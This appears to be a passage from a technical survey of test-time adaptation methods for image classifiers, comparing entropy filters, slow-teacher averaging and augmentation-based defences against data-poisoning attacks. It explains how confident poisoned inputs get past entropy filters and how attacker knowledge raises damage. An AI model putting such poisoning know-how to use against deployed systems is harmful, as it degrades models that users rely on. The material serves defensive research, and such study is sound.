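Setting the derivative to zero for $p > 0.5$ gives $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{2p-1}$, which holds at $p \approx 0.82$. So an input changes a two-class model most when the model gives one class a probability of about 82%, and not at all when it gives each class 50%.

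The pattern is similar with ten classes. This table gives the push on the leading class's score when the other nine classes share the remaining probability evenly:

| Probability of leading class | Entropy | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (even spread) | 2.30 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.99 | 0.43 |
| 67% | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The push peaks at an entropy of about 1.36, so EATA's threshold of 0.921 removes the inputs with the largest push. But an input just under the threshold still has almost 90% of the maximum push, and EATA's weighting keeps the effect high for some way below the threshold. At 90% confidence the push is down to 0.40, but the weight of 1.5 brings it back to about 0.58.

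The ideal target for high-entropy poison, an even spread over nine wrong classes, also has a gradient of zero, so a poisoned image that reached it exactly would not directly push the scores. Real poisoned images presumably fall short of it, in the range where the push is large. The small gradient at 99% helps explain why low-entropy poison has to make up a large share of the stream before it does much harm to Tent.

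The change in a weight also depends on how strongly that weight affects the scores for the particular image, which entropy doesn't measure. While developing SAR, Niu and colleagues plotted entropy against the size of the full gradient for noisy ImageNet-C images. Many uncertain images had large gradients, but some had small ones, and some confident images had large ones. The confident images with large gradients led them to add the search for flat minima.

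Gradient clipping limits the size of updates directly, so it also tests whether large updates cause the harm. A tight limit left the model barely more accurate than one that never adapted, and a looser limit let it collapse.

An experiment by Gong and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with the usual explanation. They mixed 10,000 benign images with 10,000 random ones and tracked the gradients from the random images. With ordinary entropy minimisation, these gradients quickly shrank as the model became confident about meaningless images, and its accuracy on benign images fell. With the search for flat minima, the gradients stayed large and accuracy improved. The harm came from the model fitting the noise, and a large gradient was a sign that it hadn't yet done so.

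Gong and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that higher-entropy inputs cause more drift, because in their model of adaptation noisy inputs add their average entropy to the objective. But how far the weights move depends on the gradient of that term rather than its size, and the gradient is zero when entropy is at its maximum, where the predicted probabilities are spread evenly across the classes.

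Filtering out uncertain inputs is still reasonable because it removes many of the inputs with large gradients, as well as predictions that are more likely to be wrong. But low entropy doesn't guarantee a small update, and thousands of small updates can still be harmful if they change the weights in the same direction.

### EATA and SAR under attack

Su and colleagues tested both methods under the protocol described earlier, with half of the stream poisoned. The figures are benign error in per cent.

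| Test set and method | No attack | High-entropy poison | Low-entropy poison | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, EATA | 18.03 | 29.73 | 45.20 | 43.81 |
| CIFAR10-C, SAR | 18.94 | 24.56 | 26.80 | 43.81 |
| CIFAR100-C, EATA | 32.20 | 37.86 | 47.30 | 46.23 |
| CIFAR100-C, SAR | 31.62 | 56.09 | 43.25 | 46.23 |
| ImageNet-C, SAR | 61.26 | 72.58 | 64.31 | 82.08 |

On CIFAR10-C, both methods do far better than Tent against high-entropy poison. EATA is much weaker against low-entropy poison, which leaves it slightly worse than with no adaptation on both CIFAR sets, as expected from the threshold example.

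SAR uses the same kind of threshold, but low-entropy poison adds only about 8 points to its error on CIFAR10-C, compared with 27 for EATA. SAR doesn't give confident inputs extra weight, and its search for flat minima may reduce their effect. It may also be harder to poison because it learns more slowly, which would limit its gains from adapting too. Gong and colleagues used a learning rate for SAR one-twentieth of EATA's, and SAR's accuracy on benign CIFAR10-C images was 78.3%, almost the same as the 78.4% from batch statistics alone.

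On CIFAR100-C, high-entropy poison raised SAR's error from 31.62% to 56.09%, well above the source model's, even though SAR's filter is meant to discard high-entropy inputs. The looser threshold is one possible reason. With 100 classes, the threshold is 1.84, so a prediction split evenly over six wrong classes still counts as reliable because its entropy is 1.79. EATA also admits such inputs, but it gives them about a sixth of the weight of a fully confident one, which may be why its error rose by less than 6 points.

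Another result from the same study supports this explanation. When Su and colleagues stopped matching the poison's internal features to those of benign images, high-entropy poison had no real effect on SAR on CIFAR100-C, where the error was 31.68%. The matching may make the poison less uncertain, so that more of it passes the filter. But the matching also helps the damage carry over to benign images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

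Low-entropy poison without matched features raised EATA's error on CIFAR10-C only to 20.16%, so getting past the filter wasn't enough by itself. Error also rose with the attacker's knowledge of the current model. It reached 23.28% when the attacker kept using the source model, 45.20% with a copy updated from the model's answers, and 52.32% with the actual weights. Poison that gets a confident prediction from an outdated copy may not get one from the adapted model, so hiding the weights protects the filter only if the attacker can't keep the copy up to date. Nguyen and Nguyen's targeted attack from 2026 also gets past entropy filters.

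Su and colleagues also tried smaller attack budgets on CIFAR10-C:

| Method and attack budget | No attack, benign error (%) | High-entropy poison (%) | Low-entropy poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA, 10% | 17.99 | 19.59 | 22.20 |
| EATA, 20% | 17.76 | 20.10 | 28.29 |
| SAR, 10% | 18.95 | 19.33 | 19.90 |
| SAR, 20% | 18.90 | 20.74 | 21.30 |

At 10% poison, both methods keep most of what they gain from adapting, with either type of poison. High-entropy poison adds 1.6 points to EATA's error, compared with more than 18 for Tent. Low-entropy poison harms EATA more, adding 4.2 points to its error, compared with 1.7 for Tent, which has no filter.

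A filter can increase the influence of poisoned inputs that the model is confident about, because it removes benign inputs. If the attacker supplies 10% of a stream, all of it confident enough to pass, and the filter admits 53% of the benign inputs, as EATA's did on the noisy ImageNet-C images, then poison makes up 17% of what the model learns from. EATA also gives confident inputs extra weight, which would further increase the poison's influence. The increase from filtering is probably smaller on CIFAR10-C, where EATA discards fewer images.

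### What a strict filter costs

Lowering the threshold keeps out more poison but leaves the model less to learn from. In tests without an attacker, Niu and colleagues tried EATA thresholds from $0.20 \ln K$ to $0.55 \ln K$ on noisy ImageNet-C images and got the best results between $0.4 \ln K$ and $0.5 \ln K$. Lower thresholds removed too many images for the model to adapt well, and higher ones let in harmful images. Su and colleagues used a threshold of $0.05 \ln K$, far below this range, although on a different test set.

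Entropy filters leave the fewest inputs to learn from when the model most needs to adapt. EATA's entropy threshold admitted 37,943 of 50,000 images at a moderate level of Gaussian noise, but only 26,694 at the highest level. Heavier corruption makes the model less certain about all its inputs, and the filter can't distinguish this uncertainty from the effect of an attack.

*REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) describes further problems with discarding inputs when a model sees each one only once. Some inputs never contribute to an update. The model makes few updates early on, when its entropy is still high, so it adapts slowly. The inputs that pass the filter may over-represent some classes, and the result depends on the order in which inputs arrive. These problems are worst when inputs arrive one at a time.

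Ignoring the extra weights, EATA's cut-off amounts to minimising $\min(H, E_0)$, which is flat above the threshold $E_0$, so inputs with higher entropy have no effect. REALM, by Seto and colleagues, replaces this function with a smooth curve that flattens gradually, and it learns the curve's shape and scale during adaptation. They found that this improved accuracy, especially early in the stream. However, poisoned inputs with high entropy keep some influence, and an attacker's inputs would also help to set the curve.

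Very strict selection can fail even on a stream without noise or poison. When Gong and colleagues used SoTTA's confidence threshold without its class balancing or its search for flat minima, accuracy on benign CIFAR10-C images was 34.9%, compared with 57.7% for the source model. Most likely, the memory of selected images fills up with classes the model already favours, and training on it strengthens that bias. Adding the search for flat minima raised accuracy to 82.3%.

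The right confidence threshold also depends on the dataset. SoTTA uses 0.99 on CIFAR10-C, but Gong and colleagues lowered it to 0.66 on CIFAR100-C and 0.33 on ImageNet-C, because a model usually assigns a lower probability to its top class when there are more classes. At 0.33, the filter accepts some predictions that are more likely wrong than right by the model's own probabilities, and a poisoned input would need to put only a third of the probability on a wrong class to pass.

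EATA's threshold scales with $\ln K$, which should help, but its results still vary widely. Without any attack, Su and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67.80% (an error of 32.20%) for EATA on CIFAR100-C, a clear improvement on the source model. Gong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 23.5% on the same test set, below their source model's 33.2%. The studies used different networks, which could account for much of the gap. The redundancy test may also have contributed, because Gong and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.4. With 100 classes, a class has to reach about four times its equal share of the average prediction before that limit takes effect, compared with 1.3 times with ten classes.

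## Learning from a slowly changing copy

An entropy filter controls which inputs a model learns from, but the model still produces the pseudo-labels with the weights it is updating. A slow teacher produces them instead, using a moving average of the weights of the *student*, the copy updated by gradient steps. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, in which only some training examples have labels. Wang, Fink and colleagues brought it to continual test-time adaptation with CoTTA.

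### One step of CoTTA

Both copies start from the source weights $\theta_0$. When a batch arrives, the teacher gives each image a probability $q_c$ for every class, and these probabilities serve as the pseudo-label. The student predicts its own probabilities $p_c$ for the image. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, which is lowest when the student's prediction matches the teacher's:

$$L = -\sum_c q_c \ln p_c$$

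The student takes one gradient step to reduce this loss, and the teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's new weights. CoTTA returns the prediction the teacher made before that move, so a batch can change its own predictions only through the batch statistics, which CoTTA recomputes for each batch.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$, so the step lowers the score of any class to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does. Suppose the student's prediction is 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, as in the earlier example, and the teacher's is 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. A step of size 1 on the scores changes the student's prediction to 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11, whereas Tent's step raised the leading class to 0.79. If the second class is correct, the teacher has kept the student from reinforcing a mistake. But the loss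 doesn't use the true label, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

Wang, Fink and colleagues gave two reasons for averaging the model's weights. An average over many training steps often makes a more accurate model than the weights from the last step. It also contains information from earlier versions of the model, so it should lose less of what the source model learned.

On CIFAR10-C, CoTTA with only the teacher had an error of 18.3%, more than two points below both Tent and batch statistics alone. Adding CoTTA's other two parts, which average the teacher's labels over altered copies of an image and reset a few student weights at random, lowered the error to 16.2%. The teacher-only version did worse than Tent on the first corruption in the stream (27.2% against 24.8%) but better on the last (19.9% against 24.9%). The comparison with Tent doesn't isolate the teacher's effect,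 because CoTTA, unlike Tent, trains every weight in the network.

### Robust Mean Teacher

*Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (Döbler, Marsden and Yang, 2022) kept the averaging rule but changed the loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, the student learns nothing from an image when it agrees exactly with the teacher, because $p_k - q_k$ is then zero. Döbler and colleagues saw this as a missed opportunity, because if a mild change in conditions leaves the model right but less certain, and the model doesn't adjust, the next change may make it wrong.

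Their symmetric cross-entropy adds the same expression with the two predictions swapped:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = -\sum_c q_c \ln p_c \;-\; \sum_c p_c \ln q_c$$

With two classes, where the student gives one of them probability $p$ and the teacher gives it $q$, the derivative with respect to $p$ is

$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)} + \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, the first term is zero and the second is about −2.2, so a gradient step makes the student more confident. When the two copies agree, this second term equals the derivative of Tent's entropy. The symmetric loss restores Tent's push towards confidence, but the teacher sets its direction. The push is strongest where the teacher is most confident, which helps when the teacher is right. It would presumably also strengthen the effect of low-entropy poison that the teacher labels confidently but wrongly, although Döbler and colleagues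 did not test poisoned inputs.

Robust Mean Teacher also adds the student's scores to the teacher's before choosing an answer, because the student adjusts to new conditions sooner. This weakens the protection, since a sudden change in the student immediately affects the answers. A further loss term pulls each image's internal features towards the average features of the nearest class in the source data. Unlike the teacher, these averages never change, so they provide a fixed reference point. Before deployment, the method runs a short warm-up on 50,000 source images.

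On CIFAR10-C, a plain teacher with ordinary cross-entropy had an error of 18.8%. The symmetric loss reduced it to 17.9%, and the full method reached 14.5%, or 13.9% when it also retrained on labelled source images during use. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still uses the symmetric loss and outputs the mean of the student's and teacher's predictions.

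### How fast the teacher follows

Write $\theta_n$ for the student's weights after batch $n$ and $\theta'_n$ for the teacher's. The averaging rule is

$$\theta'_n = \beta\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_n$$

The averaging factor $\beta$ (unrelated to the normalisation shift of the same name) is typically 0.999, according to Maharana and colleagues. At each batch, every teacher weight becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the corresponding student weight.

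Applying the rule twice gives $\theta'_2 = \beta^2\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\beta\,\theta_1 + (1-\beta)\,\theta_2$. After $n$ batches it becomes

$$\theta'_n = \beta^n\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta_i$$

The teacher is a weighted average of the source model and every version of the student so far. The newest student has a weight of 0.1%, and the student from 693 batches earlier has half that weight.

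Suppose an attack moves the student's weights a distance $D$ from where they would otherwise have been. If the student returns after one batch, the teacher moves by only $0.001D$, and even that fades. If the student stays displaced for $n$ batches, the teacher moves by $(1-\beta^n)D$:

| Batches for which the student stays displaced | Teacher's displacement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% of $D$ |
| 100 | about 10% |
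| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Averaging therefore blocks brief disturbances but only delays the effect of sustained ones. The delay depends on the number of batches, not hours or images. A thousand batches contain 64,000 images at a batch size of 64, but only 10,000 at a batch size of ten, which is a single corruption in CIFAR10-C.

The figure for a one-batch shock also assumes that the student returns to where it was. Averaging doesn't move the student, so the teacher's labels have to bring it back. In a simple model, each new batch moves the student a fixed fraction of the way to the teacher, while the teacher keeps moving towards the student at its usual rate. If that fraction is 10%, the two meet about 1% of $D$ away from where they began, and if it is 1%, they meet about 9% away. This displacement doesn't fade, because nothing pulls either copy back towards $\theta_0$.

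The slow teacher also delays useful learning. It takes 693 batches to absorb half of any change, helpful or harmful, which is probably why CoTTA's teacher did worse than Tent on the first corruption.

### Why averaging may only postpone collapse

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, argued that a moving teacher delays collapse but does not prevent it. They start from the source model's share of the average, which is $\beta^n$ after $n$ batches and decays towards zero. One pass through CIFAR10-C takes about 2,350 batches of 64 images and leaves the source model with a share of about 10%. With batches of ten images, a pass takes 15,000 batches and the share falls to 0.00003%.

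The decline in the source model's formal share of the teacher's average is simple arithmetic, but it doesn't establish any harm. The past students in the average also started from $\theta_0$, so if the student never moves far, the teacher stays close to the source model even when that share is nearly zero.

The argument therefore also needs the student to pick up errors. Sójka and colleagues split each of its updates into two parts:

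$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + d_n + \epsilon_n$$

Here $d_n$ is the step that correct labels would have produced, and $\epsilon_n$ is the error that wrong pseudo-labels add. Substituting this into the average gives

$$\theta'_n = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(1-\beta^{\,n-j+1}\right)(d_j+\epsilon_j)$$

An error in the student enters the teacher at 0.1% of its full size and grows towards 100% over time, because every later student inherits it. Giving old students less and less weight in the average doesn't remove their errors; only a later update in the opposite direction can.

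Finally, a teacher that has absorbed errors produces worse labels, which cause larger errors in the student's next updates, and these pass into the teacher. The argument depends on this feedback, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. Errors in random directions would partly cancel out, and updates from correct labels could reverse others. Nothing in the averaging prevents a collapse, but whether one happens depends on the data and the step size.

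An earlier analysis makes the role of the feedback clearer. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, studied a model simple enough to work out exactly. Its inputs are points on a line from two groups, 0 and 1, with centres $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The model assigns each point to a group and updates its estimate of that group's centre with a moving average. At step $t$, a fraction $\epsilon_t$ of the points it assigns to group 0 really belong to group 1. Write $d_t$ for the expected distance from the estimated centre of group 0 to the true centre of group 1. (These symbols differ in meaning from those in the previous argument.) The model collapses when the estimate for group 0 moves so far towards the other group that it covers all the data. The change in the distance satisfies

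$$d_t - d_{t-1} \;\le\; (1-\beta)\,p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the share of points that belong to group 0. Suppose the centres are 10 units apart and 20% of the points assigned to group 0 are wrong. The bracket is negative until the distance has fallen to 8, where it reaches zero. A constant error rate thus shifts the estimate by 2 units and no further. For the drift to continue towards collapse, the error rate itself has to keep rising, which is the feedback that Sójka and colleagues describe.

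The averaging factor appears only outside the bracket, so it affects how fast the estimate moves but not whether it moves towards collapse. For the same sequence of errors, a slower teacher would only take longer to fail. However, Hoang and colleagues imposed the errors by flipping labels instead of using the model's own errors, so the analysis doesn't show how often real streams produce a rising error rate.

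### Twenty passes instead of one

Most tests of CoTTA and similar methods stop after one pass through the corruptions. Sójka and colleagues ran much longer streams and compared each moving teacher with a *frozen teacher*, whose weights stay at $\theta_0$ because $\beta$ equals 1. The student continues to learn, and its outputs are used as the predictions instead of the teacher's.

The first experiment used CoTTA's loss and a teacher, without the random resets or any other safeguard. The table shows the student's accuracy in per cent.

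| Stream | Source model | Moving teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one pass | 18.0 | 27.3 | 28.8 |
| ImageNet-C, 20 passes | 18.0 | 7.9 | 31.3 |
| CCC, medium difficulty | 16.8 | 1.6 | 27.2 |

After one pass, the two teachers give almost equally good results. Over 20 passes, the version with the moving teacher averages less than half the source model's accuracy, and it starts to decline after the second or third pass. This is the cleanest evidence that averaging is not a sufficient safeguard on its own, because the student gave the answers in both versions and only the teacher differed.

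In their main experiment, Sójka and colleagues tested four complete methods with slow teachers: CoTTA, AdaContrast, RoTTA and PETAL. AdaContrast trains the network to produce similar features for differently altered versions of the same image. RoTTA learns from a memory balanced across predicted classes, and PETAL extends CoTTA with a penalty for moving away from the source model. They ran each method with batches of 10 and 64 images on five streams. These were CCC and 20 passes through each of CIFAR10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects) and DomainNet-126 (clip art, paintings and sketches, for a model trained on photographs).

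CoTTA did worst with small batches. On CIFAR10-C with batches of ten, its accuracy averaged 23.8% over the 20 passes, compared with 56.5% for the source model and 69.7% for CoTTA with a frozen teacher. CoTTA scored 75.1% in a separate single-pass test. If it did equally well on the first of the 20 passes, it averaged only about 21% on the other 19, where random guessing would score 10%.

Across the 40 combinations of method, stream and batch size, the moving teacher finished at least one point below the source model in 21 and the frozen teacher in three. Thirteen of the moving teacher's 21 cases and all three of the frozen teacher's involved small batches. Sójka and colleagues suggest that small batches do worse because batch statistics are harder to estimate from ten images and because smaller batches mean more updates.

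A frozen teacher prevents most collapses, but even with one, gradient steps don't always improve accuracy over batch statistics alone. In the CIFAR10-C test with batches of ten, batch statistics alone reached 75.1%, more than five points above CoTTA with a frozen teacher. The other methods benefited more from a frozen teacher, and AdaContrast reached 84.1% with one on the same stream.

To save time, Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA with one altered copy of each image instead of the usual 32. This probably lowered its scores on CIFAR10-C. In a separate check on that dataset, CoTTA was more accurate with 32 copies but still collapsed.

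Lyu, Du and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in *Variational Continual Test-Time Adaptation*. They ran several methods through CIFAR10-C ten times, and most improved over the first few passes and then got worse. Hoang and colleagues also found that RoTTA's error rose above the source model's within 20 passes of CIFAR10-C, but in the experiment by Sójka and colleagues, RoTTA stayed above 82% accuracy on the same images. The order of the images may explain the difference, because Hoang and colleagues used streams in which images of the same class tend to arrive together.

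The original CoTTA experiments had suggested greater stability. Wang, Fink and colleagues used CoTTA to label every part of street photographs taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, and ran it through the sequence ten times. CoTTA's score on the fog images was 70.9% in the first round and 70.8% in the last, while Tent's fell from 69.0% to 61.8%. Sójka and colleagues tried a similar task with simulated driving scenes that pass from day to night, repeated 20 times. At the default learning rate, CoTTA scored 50.9%, below the source model's 58.4%. At a hundredth of that rate it scored 61.5%, almost the same as with a frozen teacher. A small enough learning rate can evidently keep a moving teacher stable for a long time, but an operator without labels cannot directly tell which rate is small enough.

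These streams contain no poisoned inputs, so they test only slow drift from a model's own mistakes. An attacker could choose inputs that make the student's errors larger and push them all in the same direction. The collapses show that a slow teacher can fail without an attacker, but they don't measure how well it protects against one.

### When a moving teacher does better

Over 20 passes of ImageNet-C with batches of 64, CoTTA reached 52.8% accuracy with its moving teacher, the best of any method compared, but only 35.4% with a frozen one. CoTTA scored 36.8% on a single pass, so the moving teacher must have kept improving for some time. On ImageNet-R, the moving teacher reached 50.5% and the frozen one 39.5%. A frozen teacher's labels never improve, which limits how much the student can learn from them.

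Seeing the same images 20 times may have helped the model on ImageNet-C. On CCC, where the stream doesn't repeat, CoTTA scored 8.3% with a moving teacher and 26.3% with a frozen one, using the same batch size. Sójka and colleagues also doubt that the ImageNet-C result would last. They counted the images that the source model had classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. With CoTTA's moving teacher, this number rose with every pass, even while overall accuracy was high.

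The averaging factor can be set anywhere between these extremes. The table shows CoTTA's average accuracy over 20 passes for different values, and how long the teacher takes to cover half of a lasting shift in the student. The source model scored 56.5% on CIFAR10-C and 18.0% on ImageNet-C.

| $\beta$ | Batches to cover half the shift | CIFAR10-C (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
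| 0.99 | 69 | 14.9 | 23.6 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 55.9 | 52.8 |
| 0.9995 | 1,386 | 68.6 | 55.1 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 78.3 | 50.9 |
| 1 (frozen) | Never | 68.4 | 35.4 |

The best averaging factor varies with the test set and the length of the stream, but it is neither the usual 0.999 nor a complete freeze. When Sójka and colleagues extended a stream to 100 passes, CoTTA with a factor of 0.9999 eventually performed worse than the frozen version.

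Short tests barely reveal the harm from a fast teacher. On a single pass of CIFAR10-C, Döbler and colleagues measured errors of 13.8% with a factor of 0.99 and 13.9% with 0.999. Their version of Robust Mean Teacher also retrained on labelled source images, which may have hidden some of the harm.

Some methods use the source model and the moving teacher together. Lyu and colleagues' method keeps the student close to a blend of the two and also uses that blend to make predictions. On one pass of CIFAR10-C, using the source model alone gave an error of 17.4% and the teacher alone 16.3%. An equal blend gave 14.7%, and one that varied with the two models' uncertainty gave 13.1%.

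PeTTA, a method by Hoang and colleagues, adjusts how quickly the teacher changes. It compares the average features of each predicted class with those of the source model. As the difference grows, PeTTA slows the teacher and strengthens a penalty that keeps the student near its source weights. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, PeTTA reached 83.7% accuracy on the long CIFAR10-C stream with batches of 64, but only 13.4% on CCC, below the source model.

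Freezing the teacher would stop poisoned inputs from changing its weights and so making its labels worse over time. But a grey-box attacker has a copy of $\theta_0$, the weights a frozen teacher would use, and could predict most of the labels the student will learn from. The student would also still take gradient steps on poisoned inputs, and its answers would go straight to users.

Sójka and colleagues also updated the teacher during the first pass and then froze it. Compared with freezing it from the start, this raised CoTTA's accuracy on the long ImageNet-C stream from 35.4% to 45.0%, but lowered it on DomainNet-126 from 56.0% to 49.1%, below the source model's 54.7%. Delaying the freeze would also make the first pass the best time to attack, because freezing the teacher would make any earlier damage to its weights permanent.

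## Checking an input against altered copies of itself

A slow teacher and an entropy filter each use only one version of an image, so neither can distinguish a confident wrong prediction from a confident right one. Comparing the model's predictions on altered copies of the image gives some evidence of which it is. An attacker's changes usually form a faint pattern fitted closely to the pixels, and blurring, shifting or recolouring the image often breaks that pattern while leaving the object recognisable. If the model classifies an image as a frog but most of its altered copies as a ship, the first prediction probably depended on the pattern. The prediction is easier to trust when the copies produce the same one.

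The idea is older than attacks on adapting models. *Shield* (2018) used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, to defend against images that an attacker had prepared on a different network. A classifier that scored 80.2% on ordinary images scored between 71% and 79% on the attack images after compression, depending on the attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) averaged a model's predictions over several transformed copies of the input and, like *Shield*, left the model's weights unchanged. The averaging consistently improved robustness to strong attacks, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

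In test-time adaptation, altered copies usually come packaged with a slow teacher, which makes it easy to credit the teacher with their effect.

### When CoTTA averages

CoTTA's teacher has two ways of producing a pseudo-label. Write $q(x)$ for its prediction on image $x$, and $a_1(x), \dots, a_N(x)$ for $N$ randomly altered copies. The label is

$$\tilde q(x) = \begin{cases} q(x) & \text{if } \max_c\, p_c(x;\theta_0) \ge p_{\text{th}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(a_i(x)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

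Wang, Fink and colleagues used 32 copies, altered with a combination of colour changes, small geometric distortions, blur, mirror flips and added noise. They took this set of alterations from *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (2021), a paper on adversarial examples.

Suppose the teacher gives a wrong class a probability of 0.95 on a poisoned image. On 24 of the 32 altered copies, it gives the right class 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1, and on the other eight these probabilities are swapped. The averaged label is then about 0.63 for the right class and 0.28 for the wrong one, so the student learns mostly the correct answer. If the alterations break the pattern in only eight copies, the averaged label still favours the wrong class, but less strongly than the teacher's prediction on the unaltered image.

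The condition in the first line depends on the source model's confidence. Wang, Fink and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign that the test data has moved far from the training data. They average predictions over altered copies only when confidence is low, because they found that altering confidently classified images could reduce accuracy.

Poison can't change the source model's weights, so it can't gradually switch the check off. But a grey-box attacker has those weights, and any image that the source model misclassifies with enough confidence skips the averaging. The recommended threshold is the confidence that the source model exceeds on 95% of its ordinary images. For CIFAR-10 this is about 0.92, which low-entropy poison could plausibly exceed.

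Without an attacker, the copies reduce error less than the teacher does. On CIFAR10-C, adding them to the teacher-only version lowered the error from 18.3% to 17.4%. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from the three kinds of noise at the start of the stream, and the copies slightly increased the error on contrast and fog.

The threshold is also hard to set. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, ran CoTTA on a network that misclassified 18.3% of CIFAR10-C images before adaptation. CoTTA's error was 76.0% with the default threshold and 83.2% with one they derived from the published instructions. Since both settings failed, the threshold can't be the whole explanation, and a drifting teacher is another likely cause. CoTTA also took 379 milliseconds to Tent's 18 and used about 65 times the memory.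 Part of the extra time and memory comes from updating every weight in the network.

### A consistency loss

Su and colleagues tested CoTTA's alterations without a slow teacher. They added a *consistency loss*, a penalty that grows as the model's predictions for an image and its altered copy diverge. Adding this loss to an entropy filter reduced benign error under low-entropy poison from 46.24% to 24.01%.

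Su and colleagues suggest that the alterations move a poisoned image back towards harmless ones. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because a model can also satisfy it by giving both versions the same wrong label. If the model's prediction for the poisoned image serves as the target, the loss trains the model to misclassify the copy as well.

### How SAFER weights the copies

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) proposed SAFER, which fits around an existing method such as Tent and needs no teacher. It estimates which altered copies of the input to trust instead of averaging them all equally.

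SAFER makes four altered copies of each image and keeps the original, giving five views. It applies up to three random operations to each copy, including at least one blur or filter that removes fine detail. Koziak and Guo expect these to weaken the attacker's pattern in every copy, leaving it at full strength only in the original.

The network turns each view into $d$ feature values. SAFER rescales every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the batch of $B$ images, and scores view $v$ by its average correlation with the $N$ other views:

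$$r_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u \ne v}\;\frac{1}{dB}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \tilde z^{(v)}_{b,k}\,\tilde z^{(u)}_{b,k}$$

It then sets negative scores to zero, drops the view with the lowest score and divides the weight among the rest in proportion to their scores. If the original scores 0.2 and the copies score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the original is dropped and the copies get weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The user receives the weighted average of their predictions. Tent also minimises the entropy of this average, so the copies affect the update as well as the answer.

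The scores come from the whole batch, so every image in it shares the same weights. SAFER therefore can't drop the original view of a poisoned image while keeping the original view of a benign image in the same batch. A variant, SAFER-A, adjusts the original view's weight for each image, giving it more weight when its features resemble those of the copies.

### Results on PACS

The PACS dataset contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same classes of object. Koziak and Guo trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on three of the styles and let it adapt to the fourth in a single pass. The attacker had no access to the deployed model and prepared the images using a surrogate model trained on similar data, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy on art paintings when the attacker had altered none or all of the images.

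| Method | No images attacked | All images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 78.82 | 12.40 |
| Adversarially trained model, no adaptation | 47.69 | 47.23 |
| Tent | 83.72 | 4.98 |
| EATA | 81.61 | 7.39 |
| TeSLA | 82.21 | 45.38 |
| Tent with SAFER | 80.06 | 71.74 |
| Tent with SAFER-A | 82.60 | 48.44 |

EATA does little better than Tent, as expected, because its filter doesn't change the answer an attacked image receives. TeSLA combines a slow teacher with altered copies and does much better, but its result doesn't show how much each part contributes. SAFER reaches 71.74% without a teacher.

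SAFER lowers Tent's accuracy on unattacked paintings by 3.7 points. It raised accuracy on sketches from 78.31% to 80.28%, but lowered it by up to about five points in some styles of OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects. SAFER-A recovers most of the loss on paintings but gives up much of the protection, because it always gives the original view at least a quarter of the weight.

### Most of the gain comes from altering the image

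Koziak and Guo also compared SAFER with simpler treatments of the same images. These figures are Tent's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four styles.

| Treatment | 0% attacked | 50% attacked | 100% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.35 | 53.08 | 27.83 |
| Blur | 85.05 | 58.52 | 37.60 |
| JPEG compression | 84.59 | 80.12 | 75.82 |
| Five views, equal weights | 84.34 | 80.39 | 76.78 |
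| SAFER | 84.55 | 80.75 | 79.83 |

When every image is attacked, SAFER adds 52 points and plain JPEG compression adds 48. When half the images are attacked, the two are less than a point apart. Scoring the views and dropping the worst one beats weighting them equally by three points when every image is attacked, but by only 0.4 when half are. Koziak and Guo attribute SAFER's advantage to its weighting rule, which is true of the last few points, but most of the benefit comes from disrupting the attacker's pattern, which JPEG compression also does.

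JPEG compression needs only one version of each image, while SAFER sends five through the network (the original and four altered copies) for both the prediction and the gradient, which takes about five times the computation. Using two copies instead of four reduces this to about three times and keeps most of the gain.

Adapting on the pooled prediction seems to help. At the end of a fully attacked stream of paintings, SAFER's accuracy over the most recent batches was about 75%. It was about 47% for a version of the method by Pérez and colleagues, which averages the views equally and never adapts.

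### Protecting the attacked image or everyone else's

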